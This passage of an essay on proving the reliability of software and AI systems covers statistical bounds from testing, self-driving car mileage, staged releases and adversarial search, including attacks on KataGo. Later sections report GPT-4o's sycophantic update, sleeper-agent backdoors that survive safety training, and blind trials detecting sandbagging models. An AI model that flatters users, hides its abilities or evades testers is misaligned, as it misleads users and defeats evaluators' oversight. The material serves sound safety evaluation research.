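However many miles the vehicle drives without a fatality, the method never supports a fatality rate below ε, because the assessor's prior statement gave no reason to believe in one. The least favourable prior depends on which conclusion the assessor wants to draw. Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable prior for a bound on the failure rate differs from the one for the average failure rate, and that using one in place of the other makes the result too optimistic.

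A prior that looks neutral can greatly reduce the number of passes needed to support a reliability claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, start from the uniform prior, which makes all failure probabilities equally likely. With this prior, 4,602 passes are enough to be 99% sure that the next 46 uses will succeed. They then keep only the probabilities that the prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. In the worst case consistent with these three probabilities, the same conclusion requires 46,861 passes.

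The difference arises because the uniform prior puts 90% of its probability on systems that fail more than one time in ten, which a few dozen passes are enough to rule out. The least favourable prior puts nearly all its probability on a failure rate of about one in 4,200, which takes far more passes to rule out.

### Whether tests resemble use

All these results assume that inputs occur in the tests as often as they do in real use. If no input is more than w times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most w times the rate in the tests. For example, if some kinds of request are up to 100 times as common in use, 3,000 passes support only the claim that the failure rate in use is below about one in ten. If an input that occurs in use can never occur in the tests, no finite w exists and the passes support no bound on the failure rate in use.

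Engineers can work out which emergencies a reactor protection system is likely to face and how the sensors would respond, but nobody can do this for everything that people might type into a chatbot. A developer can sample past conversations or run a trial with a limited group of users, but Jones and colleagues point out that a trial doesn't allow for changes over time. Users find new applications as models become more capable, and attackers change their requests in response to what the model refuses. Wu and colleagues' method for sampling across several environments doesn't help with uses that the tester can't foresee. In the extreme case, the model recognises every test, and the tests may then miss nearly all of the inputs that it receives in use.

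### Whether the tests are independent

A run of passes is weaker evidence if the tests tend to pass or fail together. Suppose someone writes 30 prompts and has a program produce 100 variants of each, and the model handles either all the variants of a prompt or none of them. The 3,000 passes then provide only as much evidence as 30 independent passes, which support a failure rate below 9.5% instead of below 0.1%. Conversations cause a similar problem, since an early mistake stays in the text the model reads and can lead to others. A tester can deal with this by sampling whole conversations and counting each as a single test, though this leaves fewer tests.

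Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, calculate how much a small doubt about independence can matter. In one case, an assessor has some prior confidence that the failure rate is no worse than one in 100,000, and then 100,000 tests pass. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, they can be 99% sure that the failure rate is below 0.0047%. If they allow a 0.35% chance that failures tend to cluster, the bound rises to 10%.

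The worst case is a system whose tests all pass or all fail together. If it has a 10% failure rate, it has a 90% chance of passing the whole run, however long the run is. A system that fails independently on one input in 100,000 has only about a 0.005% chance of passing a million tests. Beyond some point, more passes therefore make the assessor less confident, because such a long run is more likely to come from the first kind of system than the second. Salako and Zhao suggest that the test inputs might be unusually easy, or that the judge might be missing failures. A few failures can raise confidence, since they show that the tests don't all pass or fail together.

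This reversal doesn't happen if the assessor can defend some probability that the system has no faults. A perfect system always passes, so the assessor's confidence then rises with more testing, but it levels off below certainty because testing never rules out the clustered system.

### Whether the system stays the same

A program that fails on one input in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random tests in a row. If the developer restarts the count from zero after each failure and the fixes do nothing, the program has a better than even chance of passing all 3,000 within 14 attempts. Salako and Muhammad describe a more cautious rule from Bev Littlewood and David Wright, in which the developer keeps the failure in the record and assumes that the fix changed nothing. With a uniform prior, one failure then raises the number of tests required in their example from 4,602 to 9,229.

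An update can also make a system worse, so the old version's passes count towards the new one only as far as the assessor can link the two. In Zhao and colleagues' example, version A of a vehicle has driven the 69 million miles it needed. If the assessor is certain that version B is no less safe, B needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, B has to drive about 19 million miles without a fatality, and if the assessor is only 80% sure, it has to drive about 170 million. That is more than twice what A needed, because the assessor started with 90% confidence that A met the goal, and an 80% chance that B is no worse than A is a weaker starting point.

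The provider of a language model may retrain it, rewrite its standing instructions, add a filter or connect it to a new tool. Each change creates a new version, even if the product keeps its name. A model that keeps notes from earlier tasks also changes as people use it. Rerunning the old tests can expose a fault that the update introduced, but to support the same claim about the failure rate from scratch, the tester needs as many new random tests as before.

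### Whether the judge notices failures

The calculation counts only the failures that the judge reports. If the judge misses each failure independently with probability q, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate becomes roughly 3/(n(1 − q)). With a judge that misses nine failures in ten, 3,000 passes support a bound of one in 100 instead of one in 1,000. If the judge misses every failure of a particular kind, such as well-written answers with a subtle factual error, the passes give no information about how often that kind occurs.

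Butler and Finelli say that their testing times are optimistic partly because someone also has to determine whether each answer is right. People can't read three billion responses, so developers use programs or other language models as judges. For example, Jones and colleagues treated a response as dangerous if it contained a keyword chosen for each substance. This check is easy to run, but it counts harmless uses of the word and misses dangerous answers that don't contain it. A tester can estimate q by having experts check a random sample of responses. When failures are very rare, though, the sample will contain few or none, so the tester has to add known failures and hope they resemble the real ones.

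### Declaring a dangerous capability absent

Before releasing a model, developers often report that they tried to get it to do something dangerous and that it didn't. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats such a report as a statistical test. The evaluator chooses a threshold p₀ and runs n independent trials, in which the model succeeds k times. The capability counts as absent if the results justify concluding that the true success rate is below p₀. "Absent" therefore means that success is rare, though readers may take it to mean that the model never succeeds.

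When there are no successes, the test reduces to the calculation behind the rule of three. A hundred failed attempts show only that the success rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence, and showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes 2,995. The evaluator also has to consider the test's *power*, the chance that it will clear a model whose rate is below the threshold. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a tenth of the threshold rate, but it still has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 2,995 trials and so failing the test. Running more trials would let the evaluator allow for a few successes.

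Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two refinements. The first is a sequential test, which checks the evidence after every trial and stops as soon as it is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this reduces the average number of trials by up to 40%. The second is a correction for testing many capabilities at once, because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the error rate allowed for each test, here 5%, by the number of capabilities. For twenty capabilities and a threshold of one in 1,000, this doubles the number of trials for each to about 6,000.

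They applied these tools to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too little statistical power for the thresholds their policy claims implied. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly concludes that current tests are generally insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

More trials would give the test enough statistical power, but they measure only how often the model succeeds with the evaluator's prompts and tools. A better prompt might raise that rate, and a model that deliberately holds back will fail every trial. Mahran argues that pressing such a model harder may not help, but an evaluator who can draw finer distinctions may detect that it is hiding an ability.

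### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

The rule of three uses only whether each test passed. Tests of a language model can provide more information, because the model's answers to the same query vary. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. If one query has a probability of 1% and another has one in a billion, both will probably pass a single test, but the first is much more worrying. The tester can estimate the probability by sampling many answers or, for one specific answer, calculate it directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each token.

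Jones and colleagues use the riskiest queries in a small sample to predict how risky the worst query will be in a much larger one. The method has four steps:

1. Draw perhaps 1,000 queries and find the elicitation probability P of each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log P), which rises as P rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high.
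4. Extend the line to the fraction of interest, such as one in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log P by the same factor. Suppose that the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^-6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10^-4. The base-10 value of −log P has then fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. The forecast is therefore that some query in a larger deployment will cause failures regularly, even though no query in the sample came close to doing so.

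For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries that tried to obtain instructions. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to succeed. Their straight-line forecasts missed the true probability by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), although 72% were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, missed by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk, and so gave false reassurance, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

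They also forecast how often queries would exceed a fixed risk level that no query in the sample had reached. The straight-line forecast was off by a factor of about six, and the bell-curve forecast by a factor of several thousand. The rule of three could have given only an upper bound in these cases, so even a rough forecast adds information.

The forecast depends on an assumption about the tail, the rare queries with the highest scores. According to extreme value theory, the largest of many random values follows one of three kinds of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel kind, whose tail produces the straight line. They support this by analogy with the fall in a model's prediction error during training, and by the fit to their data. They don't prove it, and they suggest that future work should check which kind fits in each case.

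This assumption reintroduces a limit on the alternatives, which random sampling did not need. Suppose one query in a million contains a trigger that always produces the behaviour, and all other queries are nearly harmless. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain no triggers, so its ten highest scores will come from ordinary queries, and the line fitted to them will predict a low risk at any scale. The forecast is more precise than the 3/n bound only because it excludes tails like this one, whereas the bound holds for any tail.

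The largest deployments that Jones and colleagues simulated had at most 1,000 times as many queries as the sample. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, and they have no data on whether the trend stays linear that far. They also drew the sample and the simulated deployment from the same source, so they didn't test what happens when users behave differently.

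*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a more efficient way to do the first step, estimating the risk of each query, and then uses extreme value theory in a similar way. If a fraction s of queries have a risk above some level, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds it is 1 − (1 − s)^n. With s at one in a million, that chance is 0.1% for 1,000 queries and 63% for a million. More efficient estimates let a tester draw a larger sample and extend the line less far, but for risk levels above any in the sample, the value of s still comes from the assumed shape of the tail.

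## What failures and their absence in real use show

Testers who draw inputs at random have to guess how people will use a system. Once it is in use, its users supply inputs from the true operational profile, usually in far greater numbers than testers could. But this evidence comes only after people are exposed to the failures, and it depends on somebody noticing and recording them.

### Faults that each appear once in 5,000 years

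In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published data on how often individual faults in large software systems caused failures. Few data sets record how much people used the software, but Adams had this information because IBM charged customers by machine usage (Jones, 2020, *What do we know about software reliability?*). Littlewood and Strigini cite his finding that about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. Hatton (2000) charts the same data in eight groups, with average times to failure from 1.6 to 5,000 years.

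Suppose a program has 1,000 faults of the rarest kind, which together make each machine fail about once in five years. In a year-long trial on 100 machines, each fault has about a 2% chance of appearing. The developers will find and fix about 20 faults, and the other 980 will keep the failure rate at 98% of what it was. If the program had only one such fault, the fault would probably not appear in the trial, but a million machines running the program would still have about 200 failures a year in total.

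Littlewood and Strigini describe the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units, and the program had run for 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimate was 1,054 units, and the total running time was about 70 times that figure. The faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing each one reduces the failure rate by less.

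A long period of use still limits how bad the remaining faults can be, as Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, prove. Suppose developers correctly fix every fault the first time it causes a failure, and the pattern of use stays the same. A fault that causes failures at a rate λ survives t hours of use with probability e^(−λt), so on average it contributes λe^(−λt) to the failure rate afterwards. This is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et). Faults with higher rates have probably appeared already, and those with lower rates do little damage. A program that started with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most

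N/(et).

The bound doesn't depend on how often any particular fault causes a failure. But it requires an estimate of N, the number of initial faults, and it is only inversely proportional to time in use. For a program with 100 initial faults, guaranteeing an expected failure rate below 10^-9 per hour would take about 37 billion hours of use.

### How far a self-driving car would have to drive

Road deaths are a hard case for field evidence because human drivers rarely cause them per mile driven. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they match or beat that rate. By the rule of three, 95% confidence requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5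 years to cover that distance.

That is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed for more demanding questions and more common outcomes.

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
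| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If self-driving cars were 5% safer than human drivers, detecting the difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars. The benchmark also changes over time, since the death rate from human driving fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

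### What Waymo's record settles

Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. The figures include crashes that were not Waymo's fault.

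| Outcome, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Crash in which any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The difference in the last row is far too large to be luck. Waymo's percentages imply three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. If Waymo's true average over this distance were 7.75, it would have only a 5% chance of three or fewer, and even that average would be 87% below the human figure. Other errors are possible, since Waymo can't classify some crashes because it has not obtained the police report, but three additional serious crashes would still leave the reduction at about 90%.

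Results are less certain for categories with fewer expected crashes. Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance in Los Angeles, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had less than a one in 10,000 chance of having none. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two, so such a fleet would have had a 15% chance of having none. Across all five cities, Waymo had 12 airbag crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 241 expected for human drivers. For head-on collisions, the figures were nine and 13, which are too close to establish a difference.

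Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths, which it doesn't report separately. Its mileage is close to RAND's 275 million, but at the national rate human drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance. That rate also includes freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its comparison because it has driven too little on them. For evidence about deaths, Waymo simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, with its system replacing one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This result depends on the simulation being accurate. It also covers only crashes that human drivers have had, so it can't reveal a new kind of fatal error.

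Insurance data also support the injury results. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent car models. The comparison doesn't rely on police reports, but Waymo's involvement means it isn't fully independent. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. None of the five cities gets much snow. The record therefore supports a strong claim about injuries on city streets in mild climates, compared with ordinary drivers, some of whom are drunk or distracted.

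### Adding other evidence to the miles

An assessor who already has good reason to think a car is safe needs fewer miles of driving as evidence. In a conservative Bayesian example from Zhao and colleagues, 90% prior confidence in a very low death rate cut the requirement to 69 million miles. They suggest that such confidence could come from a separate safety subsystem with a simple job, such as bringing the car to a safe stop. Engineers could verify this subsystem by conventional methods even if they couldn't verify the neural networks that drive the car.

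A death on the road can outweigh that advantage. Zhao and colleagues' method also covers records with failures, provided the assessor states the lowest death rate any car could achieve, for which they suggest one per 10^15 miles. With the same 90% prior confidence and one death, their formula requires about 1.56 billion miles, more than three times the classical figure of 435 million. This is because, after a death, the least favourable prior is one under which a safe car would almost never kill anyone, so a single death is strong evidence that the car is not safe.

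The result also depends on how much detail the record contains. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard. If there are no failures, the required number of successes is the same whether or not the record would distinguish the two kinds of failure.

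After a monitor fails once, recording the type of failure can greatly increase the number of successes needed to restore an assessor's confidence. Suppose the assessor has said only that the rates of false alarms and missed hazards can't both be zero. If the record shows only that the monitor failed, a finite number of further successes is enough. If it shows a false alarm, no number is enough, because the assessor's statements allow for the possibility that a good monitor fails only by missing hazards, in which case this monitor can't be good. If the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure, confidence can recover, but this may take about a thousand times as many successes as it would with the less detailed record.

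Salako and Muhammad conclude that an assessor can use incomplete data cautiously and still be far too optimistic. When the kinds of failure are unknown, they recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination and using the least favourable result. Finding out which kind occurred can be difficult. If the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, someone has to work out what would have happened without braking, usually by simulation.

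### An update that users liked in tests

A crash leaves damage, and American regulators require Waymo to report it. A chatbot's failures can be much harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one that the company missed when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear.

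Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard test questions and safety evaluations, and had experts try the model. It also ran A/B tests, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Results on the test questions were generally good, and the users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some experts said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead.

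The update reached users on 25 April. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April. It thought several changes to training had combined to cause the problem, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

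The A/B tests used real users' requests, so unrealistic inputs don't explain why the tests missed the problem. The weakness was that OpenAI judged the outputs partly by users' approval, which sycophantic answers win even when they shouldn't. A larger A/B test would probably have measured that approval more precisely without revealing the sycophancy.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when its metrics looked good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let some users opt in to try new versions early. It concluded that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more often than they had a year before. A flattering answer matters more when someone is deciding whether to leave a job or stop taking medication than when they want comments on a poem.

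### Releasing in stages

If some failures appear only in use, a developer can limit how many people are exposed to them at first. Waymo does this when it enters a new city. It said its first driverless rides in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa would be for employees only. In Houston, it opened the service in February 2026 to people who had joined an interest list, carried more than 100,000 of them, and admitted everyone in August. Its newest vehicle model started with a specialist on board.

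Salako and Muhammad describe a formal version of this idea by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, who call it confidence bootstrapping. The assessor uses the record so far to calculate a lower bound on the chance that the next stage will be free of failures, and the developer expands only as far as that bound allows. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system will practically never fail and makes no claim about the other 10%. After any period without failure, the chance of getting through another period of the same length is at least 97%. If the next stage were nine times as long as everything before it, the lower bound would fall to 93%.

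Small stages work best for harms that are fairly common and quickly noticed. If a fault seriously harms one user in 10,000, a stage with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of revealing it, while a stage with 100,000 would produce about ten cases. A developer who went straight to 100 million users would harm about 10,000 of them. But if the harm takes months to appear and each stage lasts a week, the developer will reach full release before seeing any of it. Early users may also differ from later ones. Employees know what a system is supposed to do, and people who volunteer to try a new chatbot may be less likely to depend on it for personal advice.

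### Carrying experience over to a changed system

In Bishop and Bloomfield's model, a program's time in use effectively resets to zero when people start using a previously unused part of the input space. Years of answering coding questions, for example, provide little evidence about how a chatbot will respond to someone in distress. Littlewood and Strigini say that a program's reliability in one environment can't be used to predict its reliability in another, because nobody knows how to measure how demanding an environment is for software.

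An update causes a similar problem even if the users stay the same. Suppose a program has run for 1,000 hours before a fix introduces a new fault. An original fault contributes at most 1/(1,000e) to the expected failure rate, or about one failure in 2,700 hours. The earlier use provides no evidence about the new fault, so its limit depends only on the time since the fix. After one hour, that limit is 1/e, or about one failure in 2.7 hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where another fix is as likely to make them worse as better.

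Waymo's published record combines many software releases, because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. The combined record is a reasonable measure of the service's overall effect on road safety, but it is weaker evidence about the next release. Waymo uses a separate review to decide whether each new version is ready.

A good record of earlier updates helps a little in predicting the next one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if we start from ignorance about a development method and it succeeds n times out of n, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Applied to updates, this makes the next one about 92% likely to be good after ten good ones in a row. The formula assumes that the updates are alike, so it doesn't apply when a company changes its method, for example by starting to reward its model for users' approval.

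Evidence about what an update changes can make more of the earlier operating record usable. If the developer can show that the update affects only one part of a program, the record for the rest still counts. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car's overall failure rate might stay roughly constant while its neural networks change, if an unchanged safety subsystem catches most of their errors. The developer would have to show that the new networks don't make errors that the subsystem misses.

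The developer can also run the new version in *shadow mode*, in which it receives the same inputs as the version in use but its outputs have no effect. Where the two versions agree, the old record is some evidence about the new one, and experts can examine the cases where they differ. This works well for a single decision or reply, but less well for a long drive or conversation, because the new version's first different action would have changed what followed. If the new version is meant for different users, the old inputs may leave out the requests that matter most. The developer then needs evidence from the new users, which the early stages of a release can supply while few people are exposed.

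## What a deliberate search for failures shows

Some failures are too rare for random tests or ordinary use to reveal, yet easy to trigger for someone who knows how. Testers can search for them deliberately, through *adversarial testing* or *red teaming*. They try the inputs that seem most likely to make the system fail, rather than sampling inputs as they occur in real use, and they use each result to choose the next attempt.

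*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compares the two approaches on a model that generates moves in a board game and should never make an illegal one. A random tester plays randomly chosen legal moves. One of the paper's attackers uses the model's own probabilities to choose the legal move most likely to be followed by an illegal reply. Both testers could in principle reach the same positions, but the attacker steers towards those where the model is weak.

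A single failure, however the tester found it, refutes the claim that the system behaves correctly on every input. It shows little about how often the system fails, because the tester was looking for inputs that cause failures. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the system may have no failures or the tester may not be good at finding them.

### What an empty search is worth

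Let d be the *search power*, the probability that a search would find a failure if the system had one. If the system has no failures, the search always comes back empty. If it has one, the search comes back empty with probability 1 − d. An empty search therefore favours "no failure" by a likelihood ratio of

1 / (1 − d).

Multiplying the odds before the search by this ratio gives the odds after it. Testers can estimate d by planting known failures in copies of the system and counting how many the search finds.

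| Share of planted failures found | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in "no failure", starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 91% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 53% | 90.9% |

The weaker search might take just as long and try just as many inputs, but its coming back empty should hardly change anyone's mind.

A handful of planted failures gives only a rough estimate of d, the search's power. If a search finds nine out of ten, the 95% lower bound on its power is about 61%, and the likelihood ratio could be 2.5 instead of 10. To show with the same confidence that its power is at least 90%, a search has to find all 29 of 29 planted failures. Even then, the estimate applies to real failures only if they are about as hard to find as the planted ones.

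Repeating a weak search can help a lot. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of finding the failure, 22 empty attempts provide as much evidence as one empty search with 90% power. But the 10% may mean that the method can find only one in ten kinds of failure. Repeating it then adds nothing, and the ratio stays at 1.1. The kinds it misses belong to U, the faulty alternatives that pass every test and so limit how confident testing can make us.

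### The attack on KataGo

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19, and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a program that learned mainly by playing against itself, plays far better than any person. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in a three-game match, but he had a two-stone head start (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026).

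Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to its weights, and in a game it could make only legal moves. It learned from games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as its results improved.

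The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and training the attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then blocked the early pass, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A new round of training against the repaired program produced a different attack. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture.

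KataGo's strength depends partly on its number of *visits*, roughly how many positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues judged it much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, but at that setting the original KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

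The attacker is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. It wins by exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo that people can exploit too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games, according to *Human games*, a collection of the records. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

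Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. The ring positions rarely came up. A contributor to *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack, estimated that they had appeared in much less than a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's games against itself. Ordinary games gave good evidence that KataGo usually beats people, which is still true, but not that it has no weakness an amateur could be taught to exploit.

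### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring already on the board. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version playing at just 32 visits. The rule of three puts this attacker's true win rate below about 6%. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired program, and it won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo was playing at 4,096 visits.

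Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new programs to attack each one. The first was the KataGo developers' method of training on hand-picked positions, which by then had run for much longer. The second alternated between training an attacker and training a defender, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

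| Defender | Newly trained attack | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | small ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exposed a new kind of failure, in which KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then cannot take one back because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. More visits give some protection. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the December 2023 version lost 65% of games to the ring attack at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

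The nine-round defender also shows how misleading a weak search can be. It lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. Tseng and colleagues then trained a separate attacker, which won 81% of games when the defender played at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training no longer improved the attacker. Yet the last attacker from the nine rounds won 42% of games against the same defender at 65,536 visits. Someone who had trained only the separate attacker might have wrongly concluded that looking further ahead made the defender nearly safe.

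David Wu, KataGo's main developer, offers an explanation in the comments on *Beyond the Board*. Rings vary in size, in what lies inside them and in how the surrounding groups are placed, so there are an enormous number of different ring fights. They rarely come up when KataGo plays itself, and what it learns about one doesn't carry over well to the rest. He thinks an attacker probably finds one or two of the flaws more or less by accident and then has no reason to look for others. Repairing the flaws an attacker found is therefore weak evidence of how many remain.

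*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result. Mixing the two types of network lowered the ring attack's probability of success from 70% to 24% on 24 games that Wang and colleagues supplied. But the attacker in those games had trained against a different program, and the nine-round defender also did well against attacks that nobody had adapted to it.

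According to KataGo's training site, the first official release to support transformer networks came out in July 2026, and the main training run began switching to them in late August. These networks are stronger than their predecessors, but that is no reason to think they lack the weakness. Tseng and colleagues' transformer still had it, despite winning two of three games against professionals. Finding out whether the new networks have it would require training new attackers against them.

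### Planting a failure to see whether testers find it

The Go attackers looked for failures that nobody had planted, so their success rate doesn't show how many they missed. Researchers can measure this with language models by training a known fault into a model and then checking whether other people or standard safety procedures can find or remove it.

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained "sleeper agents", language models with a planted backdoor. They then applied the usual safety training, including training on examples of good behaviour, rewards for responses that people prefer, and adversarial training on inputs that had provoked bad behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the hidden behaviour could survive all of these. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour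 harder to find instead of removing it.

If a developer trains a model on every failure a search has found and then repeats the search, it may find nothing either because the fault is gone or because the model has learned to avoid failing only on inputs like those. Testers can no longer rely on the search power they measured before the training. This is a reason to keep some search methods out of training and use them only for the final check.

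*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind trial that the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran to test whether *sandbagging*, in which a model conceals what it can do, could be detected. A red team prepared five models, two of which performed below their real ability on some tests. The other three were honest but could have harmless odd habits, which the red team added as decoys. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models without training any of the five.

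The testers classified only one of the five models correctly. They flagged one of the two sandbagging models and all three honest ones. The likelihood-ratio calculation above assumes that a search never reports a failure that isn't there, which is reasonable when an oracle can check each output. Here the testers had to infer concealment from suspicious behaviour, and a flag was, if anything, slight evidence that a model was honest. Five models are far too few to establish that, but they do show that a count of detections means little without a count of false alarms.

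The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and was allowed to train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought every sandbagging model up to its full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it for removal in the short term. A tester who wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging.

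The trial was deliberately hard, with a red team that set out to fool the testers. In an easier practice round with simpler models, reading transcripts and varying the prompts mostly worked, though one sandbagger went undetected. Taylor and colleagues note that concealment might be easier to detect when it arises by accident, or harder if the model adapts to the tester's attempts. With ten models and one blue team, they couldn't estimate a detection rate.

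*AuditBench* (2026) provides a larger set of 56 models with planted behaviours, along with an automated investigator that can use different tools. The investigator did best with black-box tools, and the most effective of these had other models write a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that performed well alone were of little help to the investigator. Success also varied greatly with how the behaviour was planted. Behaviours taught through synthetic documents were easier to find than those taught by demonstration, and thorough adversarial training made them harder to find. A success rate measured on one kind of planted failure may therefore be much too high for another.

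### Searching a model that recognises tests

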